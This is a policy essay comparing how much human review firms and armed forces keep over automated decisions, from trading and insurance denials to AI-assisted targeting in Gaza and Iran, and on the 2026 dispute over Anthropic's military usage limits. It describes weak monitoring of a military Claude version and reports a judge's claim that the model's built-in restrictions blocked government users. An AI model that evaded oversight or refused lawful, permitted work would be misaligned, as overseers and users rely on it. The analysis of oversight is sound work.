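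Armed forces have a better tradition than firms of naming who is responsible. A specific person answers for each use of force and can in principle go to prison, while in a firm it may be hard to identify anyone who decided to let an AI system act alone. But armed forces investigate and discipline their own officers, who seldom face serious punishment for honest mistakes. Commanders also have strong reasons to fear acting too slowly. In the few civilian fields where an outside prosecutor can charge an executive without proving intent, the executive's personal duty is probably stronger than any that a commander faces for trusting a faulty AI. Across most of the economy that duty is weaker, and the company's own liability matters more.

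A duty covering superiors' decisions about staffing and speed would improve oversight more than requiring another signature from the operator. A commander or executive would have to answer for how much time reviewers had, how often they refused and what happened to those who did. Investigators could check these facts without proving what anyone was thinking when the system made its mistake. The records of target selection that the Senate committee proposed would provide some of this evidence if they also showed how long each review took.

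## How far each arena has already reduced human oversight

Few organisations publish how long their reviewers spend on each decision. Regulators, military inquiries and journalists have still uncovered enough to compare what firms and armed forces have done, using four measures:

- the share of consequential decisions that a person reviews before they take effect
- the time a person has for each review
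- whether a person can stop the action before it does harm
- whether oversight returned after a failure

No single measure of human oversight is enough. If an insurer's doctor signs every denial within a second, the share of denials reviewed is 100%, but the time spent on each is far too short.

Reviewers often have too little time because there are too few of them, as with the officer who had 60 targets to approve an hour. An organisation would need about 42 reviewers on 12-hour shifts to spend half an hour on each of 1,000 decisions a day.

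### Share trading

In high-speed share trading, programs place and cancel orders within thousandths of a second, so nobody approves them individually. People set limits in advance and watch the results. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell almost 1,000 points below its previous close, much of it within minutes, and then quickly recovered most of the sudden loss.

A joint report by two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, traced this "flash crash" to an investment fund that wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The fund's program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Other firms' programs passed the contracts back and forth, which raised the volume and made the fund's program sell faster. The program finished in about 20 minutes. The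 fund had once taken more than five hours to sell the same number of contracts, partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price and time.

An automatic safeguard ended the fall in futures prices by suspending trading for five seconds. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. Prosecutors also blamed Navinder Sarao, a trader in London who had been placing large orders he intended to cancel.

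Five weeks after the crash, the SEC approved a rule that paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes. Since 2013 a more elaborate version has kept prices within a moving band, and trading in the whole market stops if the S&P 500 index falls by 7%. These circuit breakers give people time to find out what a program is doing and switch it off, though they don't require anyone to approve trades. But on 24 August 2015 they halted trading almost 1,300 times, which made it harder to work out what some funds were worth.

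In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because of an incomplete software update. A technician had installed new software on seven of its eight servers, and the eighth ran obsolete code that kept sending orders after customers' requests had been filled. Knight made four million trades while trying to fill 212 orders. According to the SEC, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. When staff tried to fix the problem, they made it worse by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working properly.

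The SEC had already required brokers to have automatic limits on their orders, and it fined Knight $12 million for breaking this rule. The loss itself was a much bigger penalty. Investors had to rescue Knight within days, and it merged with a rival the following year, so in this case the market did remove a firm with poor oversight.

### Missile defence

The crews of the Patriot batteries that killed three allied airmen in Iraq in 2003 also had little time. A British inquiry found that the crew that shot down one of the planes, a Tornado, had about a minute to decide. Patriot's software had classified the plane as an anti-radar missile. The Tornado's electronic identification probably wasn't working, and the battery lacked the communications equipment to get a fuller picture from headquarters. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified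 the plane as its path changed.

After the Tornado's loss, the Army told crews to keep their launchers on standby. Ten days later, a gap in this precaution led to the shootdown of the F/A-18. According to Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), a battery's screen showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, and an officer ordered the launchers made ready, intending to decide afterward whether to fire. Because the battery was in automatic mode, it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

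In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended giving Patriot operators more control, along with new software, displays and training. It also pointed out that with so many allied flights in the area, Patriot had millions of chances to misidentify one, so even a very rare error was likely to kill somebody. In 2017 John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for decades, argued in *Patriot Wars* that people are bad at watching a machine for hours and then intervening within seconds, and that crews' training still relied too heavily on routine drills.

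Requiring human approval doesn't solve the problem of speed. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, recalls that investigations blamed errors by an overwhelmed crew.

Traders and Patriot crews both had machines that acted faster than they could, and each regained some control after a disaster. The trading pauses applied to every firm, whereas the Army could change only its own procedures. Exchanges could also cancel many of the bad trades.

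### Health insurance denials

Health insurers decide millions of claims, and a person could review each one if the insurer paid for the time. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, a large American insurer, had used a system called PXDX to help deny more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The system compared diagnoses with a list of approved tests and treatments, and doctors could sign the denials in batches. One doctor denied about 60,000 claims in a month, which would take 20 hours at the average speed.

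Cigna replied that the system was simple sorting software rather than AI, that it sped up payments for routine procedures, and that it worked on claims for care patients had already received. So a wrong denial cost the patient money but did not withhold treatment. Reviewing each of the 300,000 claims for five minutes would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 70 doctors working full-time for the two months, and cost $12.50 a claim at an assumed $150 an hour. According to ProPublica, Cigna had expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so most wrong denials would have cost it nothing.

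A lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the biggest American health insurer, alleges that the company used a program called nH Predict to cut off payment for nursing care against doctors' advice. The plaintiffs put the program's error rate at 90%, because patients who appealed usually won. But those who appeal may have unusually strong cases, so this figure is weak evidence about the other denials. UnitedHealth says the program only helps to plan care and that the company's medical directors make the decisions. In 2025 a judge let part of the case continue.

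Several states have since required a clinician to decide whether to deny care. Under a California law in force since January 2025, only a licensed physician or other qualified health professional, not an AI tool, may deny care as medically unnecessary. Arizona's law, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each denial individually and use independent judgement. That would prohibit signing a batch of denials unread, but regulators could enforce it only if they could prove that this had happened.

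None of these laws sets a minimum review time. Cigna's denials already carried a doctor's signature, so a law that required only a signature would have changed nothing. The right to appeal is a useful check because patients know when an insurer refuses to pay and can ask someone else to review the case. According to the health research organisation KFF, patients appealed about 12% of denied requests for advance approval in 2023 in Medicare Advantage, the private version of the public insurance for older Americans. Insurers at least partly reversed about 82% of the appealed denials.

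### Target selection in Gaza

The Israeli army used two systems to suggest targets in Gaza after October 2023. The Gospel recommended buildings, and Lavender rated people by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. In April 2024, the Israeli magazine *+972* interviewed six unnamed intelligence officers and reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was a man. The officers said the army had checked a sample of several hundred names, found about 90% correct, and then approved wide use of the list.

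If both numbers held for the whole list, a person would have spent about 206 hours on all 37,000 names, and roughly 3,700 of the people listed would not have been militants. The army did not attack everyone on the list, so neither 37,000 nor 3,700 is a count of strikes or deaths.

The army denied this account, saying that it did not use AI to identify militants or predict who was one, and that Lavender was a database for comparing intelligence from different sources. It said its rules require an analyst to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would be lawful. It described the Gospel as a tool that makes recommendations to analysts, who reach their own conclusions.

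The two accounts disagree about the time and care each review received, but both have a person approving the target. Sullivan thinks outsiders can't establish how accurate the systems were. Neither account settles how targets were reviewed across the army, since officers under pressure may not have followed its written rules and six officers can't speak for every unit. If even some units spent only 20 seconds on each target, they were making decisions about lives with a review close to the kind Cigna's doctors gave to medical bills.

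Human reviewers have caught some AI errors. In Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, describes an Associated Press investigation of a language model that translated intercepted Arabic messages for the Israeli army. The model confused a word for "payment" with one for a weapon's payload, and the mistake put people on a target list until someone noticed it. Khlaaf doubts that hurried officers will always double-check.

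### Target selection in Iran

The US used AI in targeting on a much larger scale when it and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The main system was Maven, built by the software company Palantir and supported by language models, including Anthropic's Claude. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combined radar signals, images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It also identified which American unit was best placed to attack a target, and proposed a route and weapons.

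Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about Project Maven, told Justin Hendrix in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026) that analysts in Somalia soon stopped using an early version of Maven because its labels flickered on and off and marked too many things. They returned to it after a specialist worked alongside them to improve it. In early tests, Maven recognised tanks 60% of the time, and only 30% in snow, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). Those results are years old and don't show how well the system worked in Iran.

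American forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day and more than 13,000 by 9 April, according to Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* (2026). Just Security reports that the first day's total was ten times what the military could process before Maven. A Pentagon official swore in a court filing that Maven, with help from xAI's chatbot Grok, had contributed to strikes on 2,000 targets within 96 hours, or about one every three minutes.

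Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said that people would "always make final decisions on what to shoot", and that AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. Taken literally, this means a person approved every strike, but the military has not published how long people had to decide. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time to review the intelligence was "exceedingly small" and that mistakes would follow.

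Reviewers had more time per target than the 86 seconds you get by dividing a day by 1,000 targets, because many people work at once and analysts had studied many of the targets for years before the war. The 42 officers in the earlier calculation could have given each target another half hour on the day itself. Forty-two officers is a small staff for a campaign of this size, so the pace of the strikes didn't in itself make careful review impossible. A shortage of trained people may have been a bigger obstacle. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* quotes Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, as calling targeting a moribund career field. He said he could barely find people for such jobs in 2017.

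### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, American missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Other counts differ slightly. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard naval compound, in a building the US had once classified as part of the compound.

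No inquiry has published a finding that AI caused the strike. A preliminary American inquiry reportedly traced it to an outdated entry in the Defense Intelligence Agency's records, according to Just Security. The Decoder, drawing on the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a program not linked to the official target database. People reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database. Its core dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entries, and its automated replacement is years late.

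Former officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed human analysts in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). They said the target had been chosen long in advance, and that military lawyers would have examined it and reviewers would have checked it again in the last day or two. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and an internet search would have revealed the school. Albergotti suggests that AI might have prevented the mistake by comparing old images with new ones. O'Connor, by contrast, mentions press reports in which officials cite old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Until the Pentagon publishes its evidence, outsiders can't tell how much the software influenced the people who approved the strike.

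It is also unclear whether Central Command used an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. The reviewers had the authority to remove the school from the list, but apparently lacked the information that would have led them to. More time would have helped only if they had used it to look at newer images or search other records. For this reason, Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that whether AI misidentified the school is too narrow a question, and that the whole system of people, data and software needs examining.

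A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that it had hit the school. An officer from outside Central Command submitted a first version of the investigation in April, according to members of Congress whom KEYT cites, and Central Command then held on to it. The Pentagon had not released the findings by 26 November. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards, because the military then can't tell whether its tools make things better or worse.

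Some senators have proposed one bill that would require AI used in attacks to make no more errors than trained operators do, and another that would send uncertain results to a person for further review. But Just Security found that the bills don't specify how much time and information a reviewer needs. The Pentagon meanwhile announced a new programme for AI agents. Connecting its databases might prevent another Minab, but no public evidence shows that reviewers now get more time.

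### Driverless taxis

Taxi companies have gone further than insurers or armies by removing the person altogether. In 2017 Waymo first tested cars on public roads with nobody in the driver's seat, and in 2020 it opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix. Tesla started its taxi service in Austin in 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat, and began offering some rides without that employee in January 2026.

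A safety driver can override a self-driving car's decisions to brake or turn. When there is no safety driver, nobody reviews those decisions. Remote assistants can advise a car that requests help, such as by confirming whether a blocked lane is passable, but they can't react in time to prevent most crashes. In February 2026 Waymo told Senator Ed Markey that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43.

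The driverless-car companies removed drivers after years of testing, and in California they needed permits for each stage. They replaced supervision during journeys with testing beforehand and review afterwards. There is good evidence that this can be safe. Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo employees, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries.

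Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, had to put human drivers back in its taxis. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which struck her and dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. A person at the wheel would probably have realised she was under the car. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because the company had not been open about the dragging. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide and returned to the road in 2024 with people at the wheel, but General Motors stopped funding its taxi business at the end of that year.

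Waymo has corrected a failure without bringing drivers back. In 2025, Austin's school district reported about 20 cases of Waymo taxis illegally passing stopped school buses, some after a software update meant to fix the problem. Waymo recalled the software in December and kept its cars running. Nobody had been hurt, so a software fix was easier to defend than it would have been for Cruise.

### Armed drones

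The closest military equivalent of the driverless taxi is the American Reaper drone, which a pilot and a sensor operator control from the ground. A person decides to fire each missile. The crew can often watch a target for hours, and can sometimes steer a laser-guided missile away after launch. While taxi companies have removed their drivers, oversight of these drones, measured by the share of attacks that a person approves, has hardly changed since the US first used armed ones in 2001.

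Long observation doesn't guarantee a correct decision. In Kabul in 2021, the US military followed an aid worker's car for about eight hours, mistook his errands for preparations for a bombing, and launched a strike that killed ten civilians. The Pentagon responded in 2022 with a plan that placed specialists in civilian harm at its commands and created a centre to support them. Under Hegseth it cut many of those posts, reducing the oversight it had restored, without any sign that the problem had gone.

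Other drones operate with much less oversight. Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, circles over an area and dives at any enemy radar it detects, without a human approving the individual target. In Ukraine, jamming has led both sides to let software finish attacks that pilots began. Removing more oversight would bring armies limited gains, since many targets are camouflaged. Air Force Times quotes an interviewee, Matviyuk, as saying automatic targeting finds fewer than half of them.

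A Reaper drone over a country without strong air defences has a reliable satellite link, so its remote crew barely slows it down. A taxi company pays a driver wages on every trip. Each organisation has removed people where keeping them was a disadvantage. For small drones near the front, the disadvantage is that jamming can cut the link to the operator.

### AI-written code at Google

Google has published one of the few figures for the share of work that people still guide. In October 2026 it said that AI wrote most of its production code but that a person steered or contributed to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). So about 12% of changes had no human steering or contribution.

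The 12% may still have had a reviewer, because a programmer can approve a finished change without having guided it. The 88% doesn't show that people reviewed those changes carefully, since writing one sentence of instructions counts as steering the work, and users of coding agents approve nearly every request they see. Code changes also range from spelling corrections to new payment systems. A single figure can't show a trend, but if Google keeps publishing it with the same definition, outsiders will be able to see how quickly people stop steering the work. No armed force publishes a similar figure about its targets.

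### The cases side by side

| Case | Share a person reviews first | Time per review | Can a person stop it before harm? | Was oversight restored after a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated share trading | Almost none | None for single trades | Partly, by pausing the market or program | Yes, through pauses and limits for all firms |
| Patriot missile defence | Depends on the mode | About a minute for the Tornado | Yes, if not in automatic mode | Partly, but a second fatal error followed |
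| Insurance denials | All, on paper | 1.2 seconds on average at Cigna | Yes, and patients can appeal | Partly, through laws that set no minimum time |
| Targets in Gaza | All, according to the army | About 20 seconds by one officer's account, which the army disputes | Yes, before the strike | No public evidence |
| American targets in Iran | All, according to the commander | Unpublished | Yes, before the strike | No public evidence |
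| Driverless taxis | Almost none | None for most decisions | Seldom | Yes at Cruise, while Waymo changed its software |
| Reaper drones | All missile launches | Often minutes or hours | Yes, sometimes even after launch | Partly, and later cut back |

Armed forces have formally kept human approval in more of these cases than firms have. But the firms that dropped approval mostly did so where another safeguard existed, such as a trading pause or a permit. Oversight was also restored more often in the market cases, mainly because regulators, courts and legislatures outside the firm could force a change. The approval times of 1.2 seconds at Cigna and 20 seconds in Gaza suggest that, in either setting, human approval can end up providing almost no oversight when the volume of decisions is high enough.

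Seven cases are too few to score the two arenas, and they are not a random sample. Military targeting is secret by default, so the public hears about it mainly after a disaster or when a commander wants to boast. Careful refusals to strike would leave no public trace. Commercial scandals attract attention too, but taxi companies have to report crashes, and researchers can compare them with the miles driven. Even a military's own records may not show whether AI was involved in a strike. The Pentagon said it could not determine this when asked about strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI warfare is outpacing our ability to control it*.

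The tasks also differ in how much harm a mistake can do and whether it can be undone. An insurer can reverse a denial, though a patient may suffer while waiting, and an exchange can cancel a trade, but nobody can reverse a missile strike. A firm that reviews 10% of its refunds may therefore be more careful, relative to the harm it could do, than an army that spends a minute on every target. The right amount of review also depends on how often the machine errs compared with a person. Waymo has measured this, but the users of Lavender and Maven have not made such a comparison public.

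Review times are the least reliable numbers in the table. Cigna's average comes from company records, while the 20 seconds in Gaza come from an officer's recollection. Even an accurate figure depends on what counts as part of the review. An analyst's 20-second confirmation may follow a week of study by a colleague, or it may be the only review the target gets.

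## When the same model is sold to companies and to the military

A bank and an army rarely run the same software, so differences in how they supervise AI may come from the software rather than from competition. Anthropic's Claude is an exception. Companies use it to write code and answer customers, and the US military used it in its campaign against Iran. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disputed which military uses their contract should forbid, and the lawsuits that followed revealed an unusual amount about what each side wanted.

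### Two versions of Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic made for national security customers. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how these models differ from the commercial product.

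Anthropic trains the commercial version of Claude to follow human values, runs software that detects harmful activity and can sometimes intervene, and makes customers accept a usage policy. Claude Gov has a weaker monitor, which gives each prompt a risk score but can't intervene, and Anthropic can't see the scores. The military's usage policy was also looser. By January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

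Anthropic had no technical way to enforce either prohibition. Once it has delivered a model to the military, it can't alter the model, switch it off or read what soldiers type. Anthropic therefore supervised military customers less than commercial ones, even before the dispute began.

### The demand for "any lawful use"

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a platform that gives military staff access to commercial AI models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that surveillance law didn't account for what AI can do with data about Americans.

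On 9 January 2026 Hegseth extended the demand to every supplier. In the AI Acceleration Strategy (Department of War, 2026), he told officials to put "any lawful use" language into all contracts for AI services within 180 days. He also wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

Hegseth ranked delay as a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment" in the memo, and then ordered officials to measure how quickly projects deploy AI. He didn't mention human judgment over the use of force, though he also didn't tell units to remove people from decisions. He listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to rapid fielding, and created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

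Hegseth also wanted to copy the way commercial AI companies compete. Under the heading "Competition > Centralized Planning", he wrote that funding should depend mainly on how much people use each AI system and how much it helps their missions. A unit's AI project can therefore lose its budget to a more popular one. But the strategy includes no measure of harm to outsiders.

### From the deadline to the designation

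Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive's undisputed account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that many other Pentagon suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on government systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions.

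Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade any company that does business with the military to conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Sullivan points out that less than 24 hours later, the military reportedly used Claude in launching its operations in Iran.

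The phase-out allowed that use, but it is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. An email from Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, is also hard to reconcile with such a fear. He wrote to Amodei on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal determination, and said of the latest draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

### Why the courts disagreed

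Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. One, from 2010, concerns sabotage by "an adversary". The other, from 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a system, so it is easier to apply to an American company.

Lin suspended the measures challenged in her court on 26 March. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchases during a war. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the decision "a resounding victory for military readiness", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI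 tools’ in Iran conflict*.

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and that it had not given the company a chance to respond beforehand. She noted that the government had conceded Claude itself is no riskier than any other "black box" model. She also wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its suppliers, so the ruling didn't oblige it to buy Claude.

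On 25 September the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that restrictions built into Claude had stopped it more than once from doing what government users asked, and that a disagreement about its use in a foreign operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether it would work when needed. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 law didn't authorise the action.

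The two courts drew different conclusions from the same history. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes Katsas, who observed that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI for years without suffering for it. He concluded that the government acted because the company refused a contract term, since it acted only when that happened. Lin observed that the contract limits had also existed for years, during which the Pentagon gave Anthropic security clearance and praised Claude. The threats began only after the disagreement reached the press, which led her to conclude that the government was responding to public criticism.

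Timing alone can't show whether Katsas or Lin is right, because Amodei's final refusal was also a public statement. If Katsas is right, the Pentagon excluded a supplier over its terms, and other suppliers with similar terms can expect to be excluded too. If Lin is right, a company that asked for the same limits privately might have kept its contract.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not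 yet announced a decision.

The Pentagon did not wait for the outcome and had moved 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic by 10 September, its technology chief confirmed in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026). A day later, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that officials were also deploying "military-tuned" versions of leading models. Replacing such a deeply embedded supplier took more than six months, even with an order from the president.

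### What other developers accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic. The extract that OpenAI published lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", but says the models will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a clause against deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans.

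OpenAI's clause on weapons resembles Anthropic's limit but depends on the government's own rules. Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons that pass its tests, so OpenAI's clause permits them too, whereas Anthropic would have prohibited them regardless. OpenAI said it had tied the contract to the rules in force at signing, so that later changes to them wouldn't loosen it. It also planned to run its own safety software and involve employees with security clearances. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the deal's "safety layer" as "safety theater". He was criticising a rival that had just replaced his company, but the disagreement shows why a contract's wording matters more than a company's list of principles.

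xAI reportedly accepted the all-lawful-uses standard in February. The Pentagon was already planning to put its chatbot Grok on classified and unclassified networks, as Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, noted in January. Google reportedly signed a classified agreement in April for any lawful government purpose. By those accounts, its contract says that the models shouldn't be used for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no veto over lawful operations. Google had dropped its earlier public pledge not to develop AI for weapons in February 2025.

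These terms are similar enough to suggest that the Pentagon would tolerate a statement about human oversight in a contract as long as the supplier couldn't enforce a stricter rule than the government's own.

### A buyer that selects its suppliers

The simplest reading of the dispute is that a powerful customer favoured suppliers with fewer restrictions. If one of four equal suppliers insists on a limit and the buyer drops that supplier, the share of the buyer's suppliers with that limit falls from 25% to zero in one round. In the Price equation, this is selection. Anthropic also adapted, having already given up most of its restrictions to keep the Pentagon's business.

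The contract itself gave the Pentagon limited leverage. It was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year, which was less than 1% of Anthropic's annualised revenue of about $14 billion that February. But Anthropic told Lin's court that the designation and the ban on contractors could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions". Even $2 billion would be 20 times the contract's maximum annual value.

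A private customer, such as a bank, that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy elsewhere, but it can't order thousands of other companies to stop dealing with that supplier. Lin made a similar distinction when she held that the government had used its sovereign power rather than its power as a party to a contract. The Pentagon could also have moved to another supplier, which Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it do. Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* remarks that the Pentagon did not simply wind down the relationship.

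The threat can influence companies that the Pentagon never punishes. If a supplier thinks that asking for a limit carries a 5% chance of losing $2 billion, its expected loss from asking is $100 million. That is as much as a contract like Anthropic's could bring in each year, so the supplier may decide never to ask. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, warns that the September ruling widens the meaning of supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain where they stand.

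However, the Pentagon selected for permissive contracts, which are different from weak human oversight. The limit on surveillance concerned what people may do with AI, not whether anyone supervises it. The limit on autonomous warfare did concern supervision, but it would not have affected most targeting. The military could have used Claude to help propose hundreds of targets a day without breaching the limit, provided a person approved each one. The limit set no minimum time for each approval, so it wouldn't have prevented hurried ones.

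### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's defenders say it rejected a company's authority over military decisions, not human control. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Michael later testified that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. No commander under missile attack could accept that. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy, and Amodei had written that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions.

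Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objects that Lin's decision gives too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Thayer works at the America First Policy Institute, which is close to the Trump administration, but the difficulty is clear even to those who don't share its politics. Voters have no say in who runs Anthropic, though they can remove a president who allows reckless weapons. A supplier with worse judgment could use the same power to block a legitimate defence.

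A government can reject a supplier's limits and still keep people in control. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) proposes a design in which commercial models only produce analysis. State-owned software checks each result against the state's rules and sends doubtful cases to more senior people. No model can trigger an attack by itself, and an authorised person must approve every lethal action. The system also records the model version, the prompts and any human intervention, so investigators can reconstruct a mistake. The military can replace a supplier without weakening the checks, because every model's output goes through the same ones.

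Wei and Shu's design is an untested concept, but it suggests a way to judge the Pentagon's defence. If the Pentagon objected only to a company setting limits, it should have been willing to bind itself to equally firm ones. So far it has kept Directive 3000.09, with its flexible standard and its waiver, and the commander in Iran said that people made the final decisions. But in a June 2026 memorandum, Trump told the department to revise that directive while removing barriers to rapid deployment. Weaver (2026), in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, reports that the order also covers the national security agencies. The Senate's draft rules would be better evidence of commitment, because the Pentagon couldn't relax them alone.

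The Pentagon's refusal doesn't prove that it planned to use Claude in autonomous weapons. A buyer with no plans to do something may still reject a limit on it, to keep the option or avoid a precedent. But the option has value only if the Pentagon thinks it might one day want to use it.

Both sides also appealed to the unpredictability of AI. Amodei thought Claude was too unreliable to kill without supervision. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing, Katsas worried that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". If this unpredictability justifies distrusting one supplier's model, it also justifies human supervision of every other supplier's model.

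### Whether the stand paid off

Anthropic may also have gained from refusing. The day after the ban, Claude overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. The head of OpenAI's robotics team resigned in March over the company's Pentagon agreement, and employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court. Skilled researchers are scarce, so a developer that loses their trust may find it harder to recruit them.

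These are weak signs of a lasting reward. People can download an app out of curiosity and never pay for it, and signing a brief requires little. Anthropic's annualised revenue more than doubled between February and April, to over $30 billion, but demand for its coding tools was already growing fast. These figures don't show how much it would have sold if it had accepted the Pentagon's terms.

The evidence of harm from business customers is more specific. More than 100 of them contacted Anthropic to express fear or doubt about being associated with it. One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. After the September ruling, Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. These customers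 were afraid of losing government work, not objecting to human oversight.

Customers who care about military ethics can reward a company's stand only if they hear about it. They heard about Anthropic's limits because the dispute became public. If a supplier quietly negotiated a stricter contract or quietly dropped a limit, its downloads would not change as a result.

### Effects on the civilian product

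A developer with only one model could weaken that model's safeguards to satisfy the Pentagon, which would be the most direct way for military terms to change what it sells to everyone else. Anthropic avoided this by making a separate version for the military, and its commercial policy stayed stricter than its military one as long as it served both.

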